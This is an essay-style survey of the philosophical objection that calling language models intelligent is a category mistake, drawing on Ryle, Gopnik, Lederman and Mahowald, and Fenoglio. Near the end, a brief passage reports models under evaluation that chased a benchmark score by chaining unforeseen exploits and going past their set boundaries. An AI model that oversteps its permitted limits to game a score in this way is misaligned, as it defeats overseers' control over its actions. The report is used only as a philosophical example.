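# The category error objection to calling language models intelligent

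## The objection, and what a category mistake is

The category error objection is an argument against calling language models intelligent. Most people who raise it concede that these models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write and converse well, but they deny that skill at communication amounts to intelligence. In their view, someone who calls a fluent model intelligent is applying the word to a thing it does not fit, rather than overestimating how intelligent the model is. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle coined the term "category mistake" (also called a "category error") for this sort of error and made it famous in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Much of the present dispute is about whether the critics have found a mistake of Ryle's sort or have made a factual claim in his vocabulary.

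### What a language model is

A language model is an artificial neural network, made of layers of simple computing units joined by connections that each have a numerical weight. Its basic job is to predict text. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network computes a probability for every possible next token given the ones before it. After "To be or not to", a trained model might give "be" the highest probability. During training, a separate program compares each prediction with the word that actually came next and adjusts the weights to make that word more probable, as The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* explains. Training on trillions of words produces a "base model", which can continue almost any text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions.

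Developers then train the base model further by showing it examples of requests with good responses and rewarding it for answers that human raters prefer. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that this later training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, rather than adding a filter to an unchanged model. Developers also reward success on tasks that a program can check, such as solving a mathematics problem with a known answer or writing code that passes a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, the checker scores them, and training makes the steps that led to success more likely.

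Finally, developers build the trained model into other software. If the model writes a command to search a database or run a program, the software executes the command and feeds the result back as new text, and the model continues from there. The industry calls a model an agent when it works in such a loop towards a goal that a user has set. Each step still consists of predicting tokens, as Lin notes, though the loop as a whole can act as a controller that makes decisions.

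Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for concluding from the first stage of training that predicting words is all such a system does. This conclusion overlooks the later training, and it confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system came to do. Natural selection favors only reproduction, for example, but that doesn't explain how a hawk's eye works. Avoiding the fallacy does not show that models reason. To find out whether they do, someone has to study the trained model.

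As of December 2026, these systems converse on nearly any subject, and as agents they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. According to Millière and Buckner, by spring 2026 the leading models had matched or exceeded people on tests of graduate-level science, advanced mathematics and programming, and on various professional exams. The models memorise some passages of their training text word for word, but they also produce text that appears nowhere in it.

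### The argument

Critics rarely set the objection out in steps. Put that way, it runs:

1. What language models demonstrably have is competence at communication.
2. Intelligence requires something more than competence at communication.
3. Language models lack this further thing, or are not the kind of thing that could have it.
4. So calling language models intelligent is a mistake of kind, and not of degree.

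Step 1 was easier to accept when models could do little besides converse. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) describes a compact version of it, in which the models are imperfect tools because they "*only* model language". Working program code is a difficult case because it is text, but it has to pass tests rather than persuade anyone. A critic can reply that mathematics and program code are languages too, and that producing them well is still a linguistic skill. That reply keeps step 1 true by widening what counts as communication, but it makes step 2 harder to defend, because the more communication includes, the less obvious it is that intelligence needs anything else.

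The critics disagree about what the "something more" is. Some say it is thought. The Verge's *Large language mistake* cites research on language and intelligence to argue that the two are distinct, and that an industry built on models of language has overlooked this. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, argues similarly against a commentary in *Nature* which declared that artificial general intelligence, meaning machine ability across as broad a range of tasks as a person's, had already arrived. Salvaggio argues that the commentary relies on functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by what it does, not by what it is made of.

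Other versions of the objection concern the body. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025), agrees with Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, that the models' words lack genuine grounding, meaning a connection to the things the words are about. Harnad separates two levels of the Turing test. T2 is conversation by text alone. Language models pass it, but Harnad thinks they cheat by drawing on an enormous store of text written by people whose words are grounded. T3 also requires a robot's capacity to perceive, handle and sort the things it talks about, which the models lack.

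The cognitive scientist John Vervaeke thinks the missing element is relevance realisation, the continual process by which an agent comes to treat some features of its situation as important. Agency is another candidate. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, in a 2022 essay that Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes, called intelligence and agency "the wrong categories" for these systems and compared them to libraries. The philosopher Tim Crane, interviewed by Arnold (2026) in *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, holds that a mind needs a single point of view and doubts that a model answering hundreds of thousands of people at once could have one.

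These proposals do not form a single argument. Floridi, in two papers under the title "AI as agency without intelligence", grants the models agency, which Gopnik denies them. A critic who does not name the further thing that the models lack can make the objection seem plausible by drawing on all of the proposals without defending any of them, so each version of the argument has to be judged separately.

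### Ryle's university

Ryle (1949) explained the category mistake by example in *Descartes' myth*, the opening chapter of *The Concept of Mind*. A foreigner visiting Oxford or Cambridge sees the colleges, libraries, playing fields, museums and offices, then asks where the University is. Somebody has to explain that the University is "the way in which all that he has already seen is organized", not another building. The visitor had treated the University as another member of the class that includes Christ Church and the Bodleian Library.

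Two companion stories follow the same pattern. A child watches the battalions, batteries and squadrons of a division march past, then asks when the division is coming. A newcomer to cricket learns what the bowlers, batsmen and fielders do, then asks which player contributes the team spirit. Team spirit is roughly how keenly the players do their jobs, so it could not be a separate job.

All three of these people are new to the words they misuse. Ryle was more interested in people who use a word correctly in daily life and go wrong only when they theorise. John Doe can talk sensibly about the Average Taxpayer but be unable to explain why they never meet in the street. As long as Doe thinks of the Average Taxpayer as a fellow citizen, the Taxpayer will seem like a ghost who is everywhere and nowhere. Ryle thought Descartes had made the same mistake about the mind. Descartes found that talk of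 thinking and intending does not reduce to talk of mechanics, and concluded that the mind must be a second thing beside the body, with its own non-mechanical workings. Ryle called this picture the Ghost in the Machine. He accepted that people think, and wrote that doing long division is a mental process. He thought the error was to list such processes alongside bodily ones as if they were items of the same type.

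*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) follows the university story closely, though its subject is consciousness. A model, a database, a retrieval system, a scheduler and several other components together produce one smooth conversation. Users then speak of what "it" thinks, and the paper raises the question of what "it" could refer to across copies of the model and changing hardware. This is a real application of Ryle's idea, because the alleged error is looking for one subject where there is an arrangement of parts.

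People who call language models intelligent can also use Ryle's story. A critic who has watched a model prove theorems, repair software and explain its work, and who then asks where the intelligence is, sounds much like the visitor asking where the University is. Whether the comparison is fair depends on whether intelligence is anything more than doing such things well, so citing Ryle does not settle the matter in the critics' favour.

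### Neighbouring errors

Taking a part for the whole is a different mistake from the visitor's, which was to count the whole as an extra part. Someone who rates a university by its library alone has judged on too little, but the library does belong to the university, and the rating may turn out to be right. Similarly, if communication is one of several components of intelligence, then calling a model intelligent because it communicates well is a hasty generalisation, and the remedy is to examine the other components. Much of what critics say about language and intelligence makes this objection. Their opponents can make it too. Lin observes that slogans such as "just autocomplete" take one true feature of the models, their training on the next token, and inflate it into an account of everything they are or could become.

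Equivocation is a different error, in which a word changes its sense between premise and conclusion. Someone might show that a model does work that takes intelligence in a person, then conclude that the model is intelligent in the sense of having a mind of its own. Using the word in one sense throughout avoids the error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* recounts that Ryle set aside crude cases of ambiguity, "pun words" such as "bank", and attended to words whose uses are related but carry different implications. He thought that unnoticed shifts among such uses often cause category mistakes, so the two errors are not sharply separate.

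Someone can be mistaken about the word "intelligence" without being mistaken about the model. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) warns against assuming that a term refers to one uniform phenomenon when it covers many that merely resemble each other. It makes this point about language, and "intelligence" is another obvious candidate. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, objects that the name of the field lumps together protein-structure prediction, chess programs, machine translation and chatbots, partly for marketing. Someone who accepts both points can still ask whether a particular chatbot is intelligent.

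### Absurd or merely false

The most important distinction here is between a category mistake and a plain falsehood. "2 + 2 = 5" is false and could not have been true, while "The number two is blue" goes wrong in some other way. *Category Mistakes*, Ofra Magidor's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, does not define the difference, on the ground that the usual definitions fail. For example, defining a category mistake as assigning a thing a quality that properly belongs only to things of another category would wrongly include "two is odd." That sentence assigns the number two a quality that only odd numbers have, but it is merely false. Magidor instead starts from clear examples and looks for other sentences that behave like them.

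Category mistakes stay odd when they are negated. "The number two is not green" is as strange as "The number two is green", whereas "2 + 2 is not 5" is simply true. One leading account explains this by presupposition. "The king of France is bald" and "The king of France isn't bald" both presuppose that France has a king, and both go wrong because it has none. In the same way, "is green" presupposes that its subject has a colour. The account also predicts that the sentence should stop sounding nonsensical once a speaker states the presupposition openly, and "If numbers have colours, then the number two is green" is indeed peculiar but not nonsensical.

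Philosophers still disagree about what is wrong with such sentences. Ryle thought them meaningless, and that was the standard view for a time. W. V. Quine dismissed it as "a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences". Others hold that the sentences are obviously false, and sound bad because nobody has a reason to assert something obviously false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample, a sentence saying that London's temperature is either green or zero degrees. If the part about green is false, the whole sentence is true or false depending on the weather. It is therefore not obviously false, but it sounds just as bad. The negation test does not depend on which account is right, since it relies only on a pattern that all the accounts are meant to explain.

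On the face of it, "this model is intelligent" is true or false like any other sentence. Its negation, "this model is not intelligent", is an ordinary sentence that critics often assert and expect people to find informative. Ryle's own test, which involves joining two terms and checking whether the result sounds like a joke, supports the same conclusion. It sounds like a joke to say that a shopper came home with one glove for each hand and also with the pair. "She asked an intelligent colleague and an intelligent model" may be wrong about the model, but it is not funny in that way.

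One serious reply from the critics is that "not intelligent" is ambiguous. It can mean "stupid", or it can reject the question, as when someone says that Jill is not happy, she is elated. Gopnik plainly rejects the question, writing that the models are "neither truly intelligent agents nor deceptively dumb". Someone who really believes there is a category mistake would reject both a description and its opposite, as Gopnik does, but few other critics go that far.

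The other reply is that a sentence sounding natural to a competent speaker is little proof that it makes sense. The mistakes that interested Ryle sound natural, and his chief example was "there are minds and there are bodies". This is fair, but a critic who says that "this model is intelligent" is secretly absurd still has to show the absurdity, and a list of things the model does badly doesn't show it. For Ryle, the way to expose a concealed category mistake is to follow its implications to a contradiction or a regress.

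If "intelligent" does carry a presupposition, a natural candidate is that the thing described thinks. Crane points out to Arnold that thinking differs from intelligent thinking, since people can think unintelligently. The word would then assess how well something thinks, and it would not make sense when applied to something that does not think at all. Magidor's work counts against a broader presupposition, such as being a living creature. In a 2013 book, also called *Category Mistakes*, she argued that the presuppositions are narrow. A philosopher can say "not only concrete objects have colours, afterimages have them too; this one is green" without absurdity, so "green" presupposes only that a thing has a colour, not that it is a concrete object. Similarly, "not only animals can think, this machine can too, and it is intelligent" may be entirely false, but it makes sense. If that is right,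 the charge of category error rests on the claim that models do not think, which needs a separate argument.

### Who is making which claim

Many people who use the phrase "category error" are making an ordinary factual claim. Steven D. Brewer, in his blog post *The Language Game*, calls it a category error to write that a chatbot "betrayed" someone, on the grounds that the system "does not in fact engage in human reasoning at all" and has no goals. If research showed that it did reason and did have goals, the objection would no longer hold. The argument in The Verge draws on scientific findings, which later findings could revise. Harnad's version is testable, since it names a capacity that engineers might one day give to a robot. The computer scientist Yann LeCun's criticism is testable too. According to *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), he faults language models for lacking grounding and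 planning and recommends other architectures to supply them, which would make no sense if the problem were a true category mistake.

The charge is sometimes made against a claim other than that language models are intelligent. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* calls it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. One could agree with that and still think the models are intelligent.

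Bishop (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it*, invokes Ryle in making a stronger claim, that a computation, simply as a computation, cannot understand anything. No improvement in performance would count against this. But Bishop's thesis reads more naturally as a claim that such understanding is impossible than as a claim that it is absurd, and the two are different, since "2 + 2 = 5" is impossible but not absurd. The thesis depends on a philosophical argument about computation.

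*Asymmetric Communication* comes closer to claiming a difference in kind. It places meaning and accountability entirely on the human side of a conversation with a model, because of what taking part in a language requires and "not as a contingent feature of current technology". Crane makes both a conceptual claim and a partly technical one. The first is that a mind needs a single point of view. The second is that present architectures cannot support one, which depends partly on how the systems work, and engineers could change that.

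An apparent category mistake can also disappear when people learn new facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "The priest is pregnant", which sounds absurd to people who assume that all priests are men but unremarkable to people who know that some churches ordain women. Some of the oddness people hear in "intelligent machine" may also come from a factual assumption, which evidence could test.

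The numbered argument therefore has a gap. Step 3 is that models lack the further thing *or* could not have it. If they merely lack it, calling them intelligent is false, but it does not follow that it is a mistake of kind, which is the conclusion in step 4. Only the claim that they could not have it could support that conclusion, and this claim needs an account of the concept of intelligence, which a list of models' failures cannot supply. A critic who first says that models lack something, and then says that they could never have it as new results come in, has changed arguments. If a language model finds a deep and original mathematical proof, that refutes anyone who said that no such model could, but it does not affect the position of *Asymmetric Communication*, because no proof could count against that position.

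## Models as the wrong kind of thing: cultural technologies and artificial communication

Alison Gopnik in 2022 called intelligence and agency "the wrong categories" for language models. She classes them instead as cultural technologies, which are tools for passing on what people know, like writing, print and libraries. Enzo Fenoglio, a computer scientist at University College London, argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that models take part in a kind of communication in which only the human can make a claim or answer for it. Most critics list what models lack, but Gopnik and Fenoglio each say what models are. Either account supports the category error objection only if nothing of the kind it describes could also be intelligent.

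### The library comparison

Gopnik explained her idea in a 2022 column for the Association for Psychological Science, *Children, Creativity, and the Real Key to Intelligence*. It opens with a four-year-old who was puzzled to see a clock high up on Berkeley's bell tower, then decided that people must have put it there so that children couldn't reach it and break it. GPT-3, one of the best models then available, wrote that the clock was there to tell time. Gopnik compared asking whether GPT-3 was intelligent to asking whether the University of California's library was. In her view, such a model summarises knowledge that people created, without adding any of its own.

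The comparison rests on a theory of how cultures improve. Imitation spreads what somebody has found out, so others don't have to rediscover it. Innovation produces new knowledge, without which there would be nothing worth imitating. Gopnik thinks children innovate by building abstract theories that let them predict new cases and by experimenting on whatever is in reach, whereas models only imitate. In the newspaper essay that Wladawsky-Berger quotes, Gopnik wrote that a truly intelligent computer would have to learn about the world like a child as well as talk about it like an adult.

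Gopnik developed the idea with the political scientist Henry Farrell, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science* (Farrell et al., 2025). They compared models to markets and bureaucracies as well as to libraries. A market price compresses countless facts about costs and wants into one number, which buyers can act on without knowing those facts. A model similarly compresses an enormous body of text and loses detail, but unlike a library catalogue, it can also rearrange what it keeps. Someone who uses a chatbot to write a job application is dealing, through the machine, with thousands of earlier applicants. All such technologies depend on people who perceive the world, act on it, revise their beliefs and set themselves new goals. Farrell and colleagues held that large models differ fundamentally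 from such agents, and that more data and computing power would not change that.

Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, put the view more bluntly. A language model is a probability distribution over sequences of symbols, which its developers fit to a large body of text. A prompt narrows the distribution, and the reply is a sample from what remains. Telling a model to be an agent therefore only makes it produce the kind of text that would follow a description of an agent. Shalizi thinks fearing such a system makes about as much sense as having nightmares about card catalogues going feral. He argues that models supply intellect, which he distinguishes from intelligence, following the historian Jacques Barzun. For Barzun, intelligence belongs to an individual and dies with its owner, while intellect is intelligence that a society has stored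 in shared forms, such as the alphabet, which is used by millions of people who could never have invented it.

Gopnik has kept to this view as the models have improved. She defended it in a Conversations with Tyler interview, *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* (2025), and in a talk in Los Angeles early in 2026. According to the John Templeton Foundation, which supported the event, she contrasted two folktales in the talk. People usually think of AI as a golem, the clay creature of legend that comes to life and escapes control. She prefers the story of stone soup, in which travellers claim to make soup from stones alone and the villagers gradually add carrots, onions and chicken. In her analogy, the algorithms are the stones, and the writing and labour of millions of people are the rest of the soup. Gopnik uses both stories in a July essay, *What Children Can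 Do and AI Can't* (2026), and adds a third about a digital child.

### What children could do in 2023

The best-known evidence for the contrast with children is now several years old. In *Imitation versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) gave people and models practical problems in which the usual tool was missing. One problem was to hold a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve. The options were a coffee lid, which people associate with the sleeve but which wouldn't help; a plant pot, which looks nothing like a sleeve but would work; and a succulent, which was irrelevant. In a control version, which the researchers called the imitation task, participants only had to choose the object that went best with the usual tool.

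On the imitation task, 42 children aged three to seven chose the associated object 88.4% of the time and 30 adults did so 84.9% of the time. On the innovation task, the children chose the object that would work 85.2% of the time and the adults 95.7%. Yiu and colleagues put the same questions to five models, including OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo and Anthropic's Claude. The preprint gives no percentages for the models' results. The models were almost as good as people at picking the associated object, but much worse than both children and adults at picking the one that would work, tending to choose the coffee lid instead.

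Another line of experiments used a "blicket detector", a virtual machine that lights up and plays music when someone puts certain blocks on it. Some machines respond to a single block, others only to a combination. The machine and the word "blicket" were both new, so nobody could solve the task by remembering what they had heard. Four-year-olds experimented freely and worked out which blocks were blickets. The researchers then described the children's observations to several models in sentences and asked questions such as whether the red block was a blicket. The models struggled to draw the right conclusions from this evidence. They had not chosen any experiments themselves, so the result does not show how well they would have explored.

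These results come from models built before developers relied heavily on training with automatically checked problems, so they provide little evidence about current ones. Yiu and colleagues were careful to state that they were not trying to decide whether models are intelligent agents, and the full title of the final version, *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, includes the word "yet". Gopnik has since been less cautious. In her 2026 talk, she said that four-year-olds are very good at thinking of something new, but "Large models, terrible." The John Templeton Foundation's account of the talk mentions no test of current models that would support this.

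The experiments also fit awkwardly with the library comparison. A library cannot attempt to find blickets, so it cannot do badly at the task. Giving the task to a model assumes that the model is the kind of thing that could succeed. If it fails, the natural conclusion is that it is bad at causal reasoning, which is a matter of degree.

### Whether transmission can cover a new proof

A language model can produce a proof of something that nobody had proved before, whereas a library contains a proof only after somebody has written it. The model cannot be transmitting such a proof, because nobody had it to pass on.

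Gopnik's side can reply that such a proof is still stone soup, made from ingredients that people supplied. Farrell and colleagues expected models to reveal "unprecedented connections" between areas of knowledge, including patterns that no single person could see. Mathematics would be the most favourable subject for this, because theorems follow logically from what mathematicians already accept. A machine that combined known methods in enough ways might reach a new theorem without any contact with the physical world. But human mathematicians also combine known methods, mostly without running experiments, and when one of them settles an old conjecture, people call it a discovery. If the model's proof is only transmission, then so is the mathematician's, and the contrast between imitation and innovation disappears, at least in mathematics.

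Everyone who contributes to mathematics depends on other people's work, and a mathematician who had grown up without books or teachers would prove very little. This has never been a reason to say that mathematicians merely pass that work on. So the objection doesn't seem to gain support from the fact that people choose the model's problems, or that the model learned from centuries of human mathematics.

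Comparing the models to social institutions works better than comparing them to libraries. In a footnote, Shalizi observes that markets, bureaucracies and scientific disciplines achieve things beyond the reach of any individual mind. In 2025 he did not know what the equivalent feats of large models might be, and added, "Maybe we'll find out." He also retells a story about Logic Theorist, an early theorem-proving program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. Their computer was late, so one evening in January 1956 Simon handed out index cards to his wife, three children and some graduate students. Each person carried out the instructions on one card, and together they proved the theorems they were given without anyone having to understand the proof.

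An organisation can therefore produce proofs, and a model might be more like an organisation than like a person. This view is consistent with the new results, but it weakens the objection. If "social technology" is a wide enough category to include scientific disciplines, which discover things, then placing a model in it does not show that the model only passes on what people already knew. It also leaves open whether the group in Simon's building, taken as a whole, did something intelligent, since being a group does not rule that out.

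Current training methods pose a further problem for the word "imitation". Yiu and colleagues distinguish processes that pass on a representation faithfully, whether or not it is true, from processes that seek the truth by testing representations against the world. Learning to predict human text is a process of the first kind. But when developers train a model on automatically checked problems, the feedback depends on whether the answer is right, not on how people usually write about the subject. Shalizi describes fitting a model as reproducing the distribution of its training text, a description that applies best to the base model. He acknowledges in another footnote that developers can aim at a different distribution, and that training on human feedback does so to some extent.

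The cultural technology view is stronger where knowledge has to come from the physical world. *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* (Farrell, 2025) attributes the models' limits to the lack of a direct link between contact with physical reality and changes in what the model has learned. A proof checker does not provide that link. When asked what would change her mind, Gopnik described a system that explored the external world on its own and revised its views based on what it found. An agent that runs a program, reads the error message and tries another approach does a little of this inside a computer. What it learns usually lasts only for the session, unless its developers later train it on the record. There is still a large gap between this and a two-year-old exploring a kitchen, but engineers can work on narrowing it.

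### Borrowed meaning and invented names

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), the philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald call the library view of models "bibliotechnism" and begin by defending it. If a model has no beliefs, desires or intentions, its words can have meaning only derivatively, as the words on a photocopy do. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet, and so does every copy of it, including one that a faulty photocopier makes by accident. But models also write new sentences, which are not copies of anything.

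Lederman and Mahowald answer with a series of simple machines. One picks single words at random from a body of text. Each word is a copy and keeps its meaning, but if the machine happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole is an accident and means no more than a sand dune shaped like a sentence. Another machine takes a real sentence and replaces the name. It might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the machine reliably preserves the structure of the original. They argue that language models reliably preserve something broader, the intelligibility of human text. A model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. Even a new sentence can therefore get all its meaning from the people who wrote the training text.

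This defence allows every line of a machine's proof to mean what a mathematician would mean by it, but it does not explain why the proof is valid. Lederman and Mahowald point out that intelligibility is independent of truth, since "Shakespeare was born in 2023" is intelligible though false. Invalid proofs are likewise as intelligible as valid ones, so something other than inherited meaning, in the model or in the system around it, has to explain why the model arrives at a valid one.

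Lederman and Mahowald then raise their own problem. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person and give true facts under the new name. The model described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, belonged to the Committee of Public Safety during the Terror and died in the reaction of Thermidor. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but anyone is unlikely to have used it for him before, so the model probably did not copy the reference. In a harder version, a model would draw a new picture with keyboard characters and name its parts, so the objects would be new as well as the names. Lederman and Mahowald did not run this test, but they expected models to pass it.

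Perhaps the new names get their meaning from some person involved in the process. One possibility is the people who rated the model's answers in training, but Lederman and Mahowald expect that models without such training could also do the task well enough. Another is the developers, just as a thermometer can show a temperature nobody has ever thought about because its maker intended the numbers to stand for temperatures. But if two teams built the same model, one as a chatbot and the other only to measure how probable sentences are, it would be odd if only the chatbot's names meant anything. The user who wrote the prompt might supply the meaning, but the name would seem to refer just as well if a random process had produced the prompt. Lederman and Mahowald consider the reader the most promising answer, but a reader can also understand words that the wind has traced in sand, and those do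 not mean anything.

A simpler explanation is that the model intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. Interpretationism, a theory associated with the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, holds that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well. A person counts as wanting coffee because the alternative explanation is a very complicated story about cells. The theory doesn't imply that an apple wants to fall, because gravity explains its fall just as simply and predicts more. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that this evidence should make anyone who gives interpretationism some credence somewhat more confident that models have beliefs and intentions.

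This conclusion is modest, and anyone who rejects interpretationism or denies that the invented names refer to anything can resist it. It also concerns minds more than intelligence. Lederman and Mahowald remark that rabbits and spiders have beliefs and desires too. But their argument does weaken Gopnik's position in one respect. She denies that the models have agency or intelligence, and the library comparison was supposed to explain their behaviour without agency, but that explanation becomes more complicated with each kind of behaviour it has to cover.

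### A cultural technology that is also intelligent

"Cultural technology" describes what a thing does for a society, and a thing can play that role whatever its own abilities are. Librarians, teachers and translators pass on what people know, and they are intelligent. A guide dog is a mobility aid, like a white cane, but it also perceives obstacles and decides how to get round them, so calling it a mobility aid does not imply that it lacks intelligence. Farrell and colleagues leave open that large models may also be intelligent when they write that people should not view them "primarily" as intelligent agents.

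The case against intelligence therefore depends on further claims about the models. Farrell and colleagues maintain that models have no conception of truth and falsity, which is why they make things up, and that they do not revise their picture of the world or form goals as people do. These claims may be right, but they concern what certain systems can do, and Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not do all of this one day, since human brains do. The category mistake they allege is like calling a whale a fish, which is a serious misclassification but simply a false claim that we can correct by examining the whale's anatomy. It differs from Ryle's kind of category mistake, in which someone looks for the University among its buildings.

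Farrell and colleagues also suggest why people make the mistake. They argue that people have always used imaginary agents, such as Hercules and Peter Rabbit, to pass on information, and that chatbots are their successors. Farrell adds a theory from the anthropologist Scott Atran, who traces belief in gods to a mental mechanism for detecting agents, which is so sensitive that people see faces in clouds. This would explain why people saw a mind in a chatbot that had none. But people also use this mechanism when they correctly see minds in one another, so its role does not show that they are wrong about the chatbot.

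### Communication completed by the receiver

Fenoglio's argument starts from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann's account of communication, and does not depend on what models are bad at. Luhmann thought communication consists of three selections. A speaker selects some information out of everything that could have been mentioned, and then selects a form of words to express it. Finally, a receiver distinguishes the information from the act of expressing it, and understands the utterance in one way rather than another. Only this last step completes the communication. Luhmann rejected the engineer's picture, in which a sender encodes a message and succeeds if the receiver decodes the same one. If a guest remarks that the room is cold and the host closes the window, they have communicated, even if the guest wanted nothing done about it.

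On this theory, a speaker's private intention is not part of the communication, because only what people utter and interpret can affect what comes next. The sociologist Elena Esposito applied the theory to machines. As *Asymmetric Communication* presents her work, an algorithm can be a partner in communication if people interpret its output and respond to it. The algorithm need not understand anything, but its output has to be unpredictable without being random. A user who cannot foresee the reply has to interpret it, and may learn something or change direction as a result. Esposito calls this artificial communication and distinguishes it from artificial intelligence.

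If she is right, success in communicating is poor evidence of a mind, which supports the critics' premise that intelligence requires something more. But such success isn't evidence against a mind either, because Luhmann's theory sets aside the inner lives of all participants, including humans, and no one concludes from it that people don't think.

Fenoglio distinguishes people from models using the work of the American philosopher Robert Brandom. For Brandom, asserting something means undertaking a commitment. Someone who asserts that a bridge is safe is also committed to the claim that it can bear the weight of a lorry, has to give reasons if challenged, and loses credibility if it collapses. An entitlement is the right to make such a claim, which an engineer who has inspected the bridge has but a passer-by lacks. People continually keep track of each other's commitments and entitlements,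 which Brandom calls scorekeeping.

In a conversation with a language model, Fenoglio argues, only the human keeps score. He states three conditions that define the asymmetry:

1. Human receivers alone enforce the standards of correctness.
2. Human participants alone bear commitments and accountability. If a company acts on a false answer, the consequences fall on the people who endorsed and deployed the system.
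3. The standing of an output depends entirely on human uptake. An output that nobody reads has none, however coherent it is.

Fenoglio concludes that a model that invents a fact has not made a mistake, because it never committed to being right, and that "hallucination" describes the reader's disappointed expectation. He also considers the idea of artificial general intelligence a category error, because intelligence "in the relevant sense" exists only within the social practices that give judgement and responsibility their meaning. In his view, better models would not change this and would only make the asymmetry easier to forget. He accepts research suggesting that models can report some of their internal states, if unreliably, but regards it only as evidence of causes and effects inside a machine. He writes that "No behavioral evidence can satisfy a positional criterion," because making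 a commitment means occupying a position in which others can challenge and sanction you.

### Intelligence or social standing

Fenoglio acknowledges that this immunity to behavioural evidence is by design, which raises the suspicion that his criterion is about something other than intelligence.

Of the three conditions, only the second, accountability, can distinguish people from models. If receivers complete all communication, as Luhmann held, then a human speaker's words also depend on uptake, and an unopened letter has no more standing than an unread chatbot reply. Correctness doesn't always depend on the receiver either. Mathematicians chose the rules of inference, but whether a particular proof follows them does not depend on anyone reading it. An unread proof can be valid even though it has no standing in mathematics.

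Accountability and intelligence often occur without each other. Yiu and colleagues note that crows and chimpanzees invent new uses for tools, and that biologists have often treated this as a distinctive mark of intelligence. Yet a crow makes no commitments and nobody holds it to any. A limited company makes promises, owes debts and can lose a lawsuit, but few people would call it intelligent for that reason. Fenoglio may use the phrase "in the relevant sense" to deal with such cases, by restricting his claim to intelligence as it exists among people who exchange reasons. If so, he has shown that models lack something crows also lack, and it would not be a category error to call a model intelligent in the sense that applies to a crow.

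Fenoglio would probably reject the distinction between standing and ability. His argument comes from Wittgenstein, who observed that any series of responses fits more than one rule. A pupil who writes 2, 4, 6, 8 might be adding two, or might be following a rule that changes after a thousand. Nothing about the pupil in isolation settles which continuation is correct. A community settles it by correcting its members, so on this view understanding a rule is a status within a practice, not an inner possession. This is a serious position, but it applies to isolated systems, and language models are not isolated. They learned from people's writing, people rated their answers in training, and users correct them every day, much as teachers correct the pupil. If Fenoglio replies that a model receives corrections without answering for its errors, his objection is again about accountability.

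Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?* also draws on Brandom and, like Fenoglio, denies that models have minds or intentions, but concludes that they already take part in linguistic practice. When a model writes that the capital of France is Paris, people infer that Paris is in France and plan trips accordingly, and if someone challenges the answer, the model adjusts it. Leighton calls this responsiveness to norms, but argues that models lack ownership of norms, which means treating one's claims as commitments that one can be held to. Two-year-olds are in a somewhat similar position, since a child who points at a cookie and says "want" communicates perfectly well before she can form elaborate intentions about what the listener will recognise. Leighton and Fenoglio agree on almost all the facts about models, but differ over how much of the practice an entity must join to count as a participant, which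 again is not a question about how well it can think.

In July 2026, OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face reported a security incident in which models under evaluation, pursuing a high score on a narrow benchmark, chained together exploits that nobody had foreseen and went beyond the boundary set for them. Fenoglio insists that the models did not acquire a goal of their own or any responsibility. He argues that people set the objective and configured the permissions, and that people had to answer for the result. He is surely right that calling the system an escaped agent could let those people off too lightly. But one can accept all of this and still think that finding the exploits took intelligence, as finding a way into a building might for a burglar.

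Fenoglio also leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems normative standing. Suppose a country passed a law under which a model had to hold its own insurance and defend its claims before a tribunal, and would lose its licence if they proved false too often. The model might then occupy something like the position he describes, though it would solve exactly the same problems as it had the day before. A law could plausibly create responsibility in this way, but it could not make a model more intelligent.

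## What "intelligence" is taken to mean

Step 2 of the category error objection claims that intelligence requires more than competence at communication. Judging that claim requires an account of what intelligence is, and researchers have proposed many. In 1986 two dozen prominent psychologists gave somewhat different definitions, as the computer scientist François Chollet recounts in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), and by 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had collected about 70. Five accounts, including Ryle's, are enough to show what critics and defenders of language models disagree about.

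Three cases are useful for testing each account. The first two come from a pseudonymous engineer's forum post, *Is your "AI Assistant" smarter than an Orangutan?* The first is a pocket calculator, which can give the square root of 529, though hardly anyone calls it intelligent. The second is a hypothetical orangutan that waits until the zookeeper has gone and then uses a tool to force the lock on its enclosure. The third is a language model working as an agent in 2026. A user asks it to make an old program run on a new operating system. It works for several hours without help, reading the code, making a change, running the tests, tracing a failure to its own change and trying a different repair.

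The engineer defined intelligence as the ability to take in new information and change in response, and ranked the orangutan above every chatbot. Another user objected that an automatic door also perceives and reacts. The objection is fair, because a useful definition has to distinguish the door's single reaction from the orangutan's varied ones.

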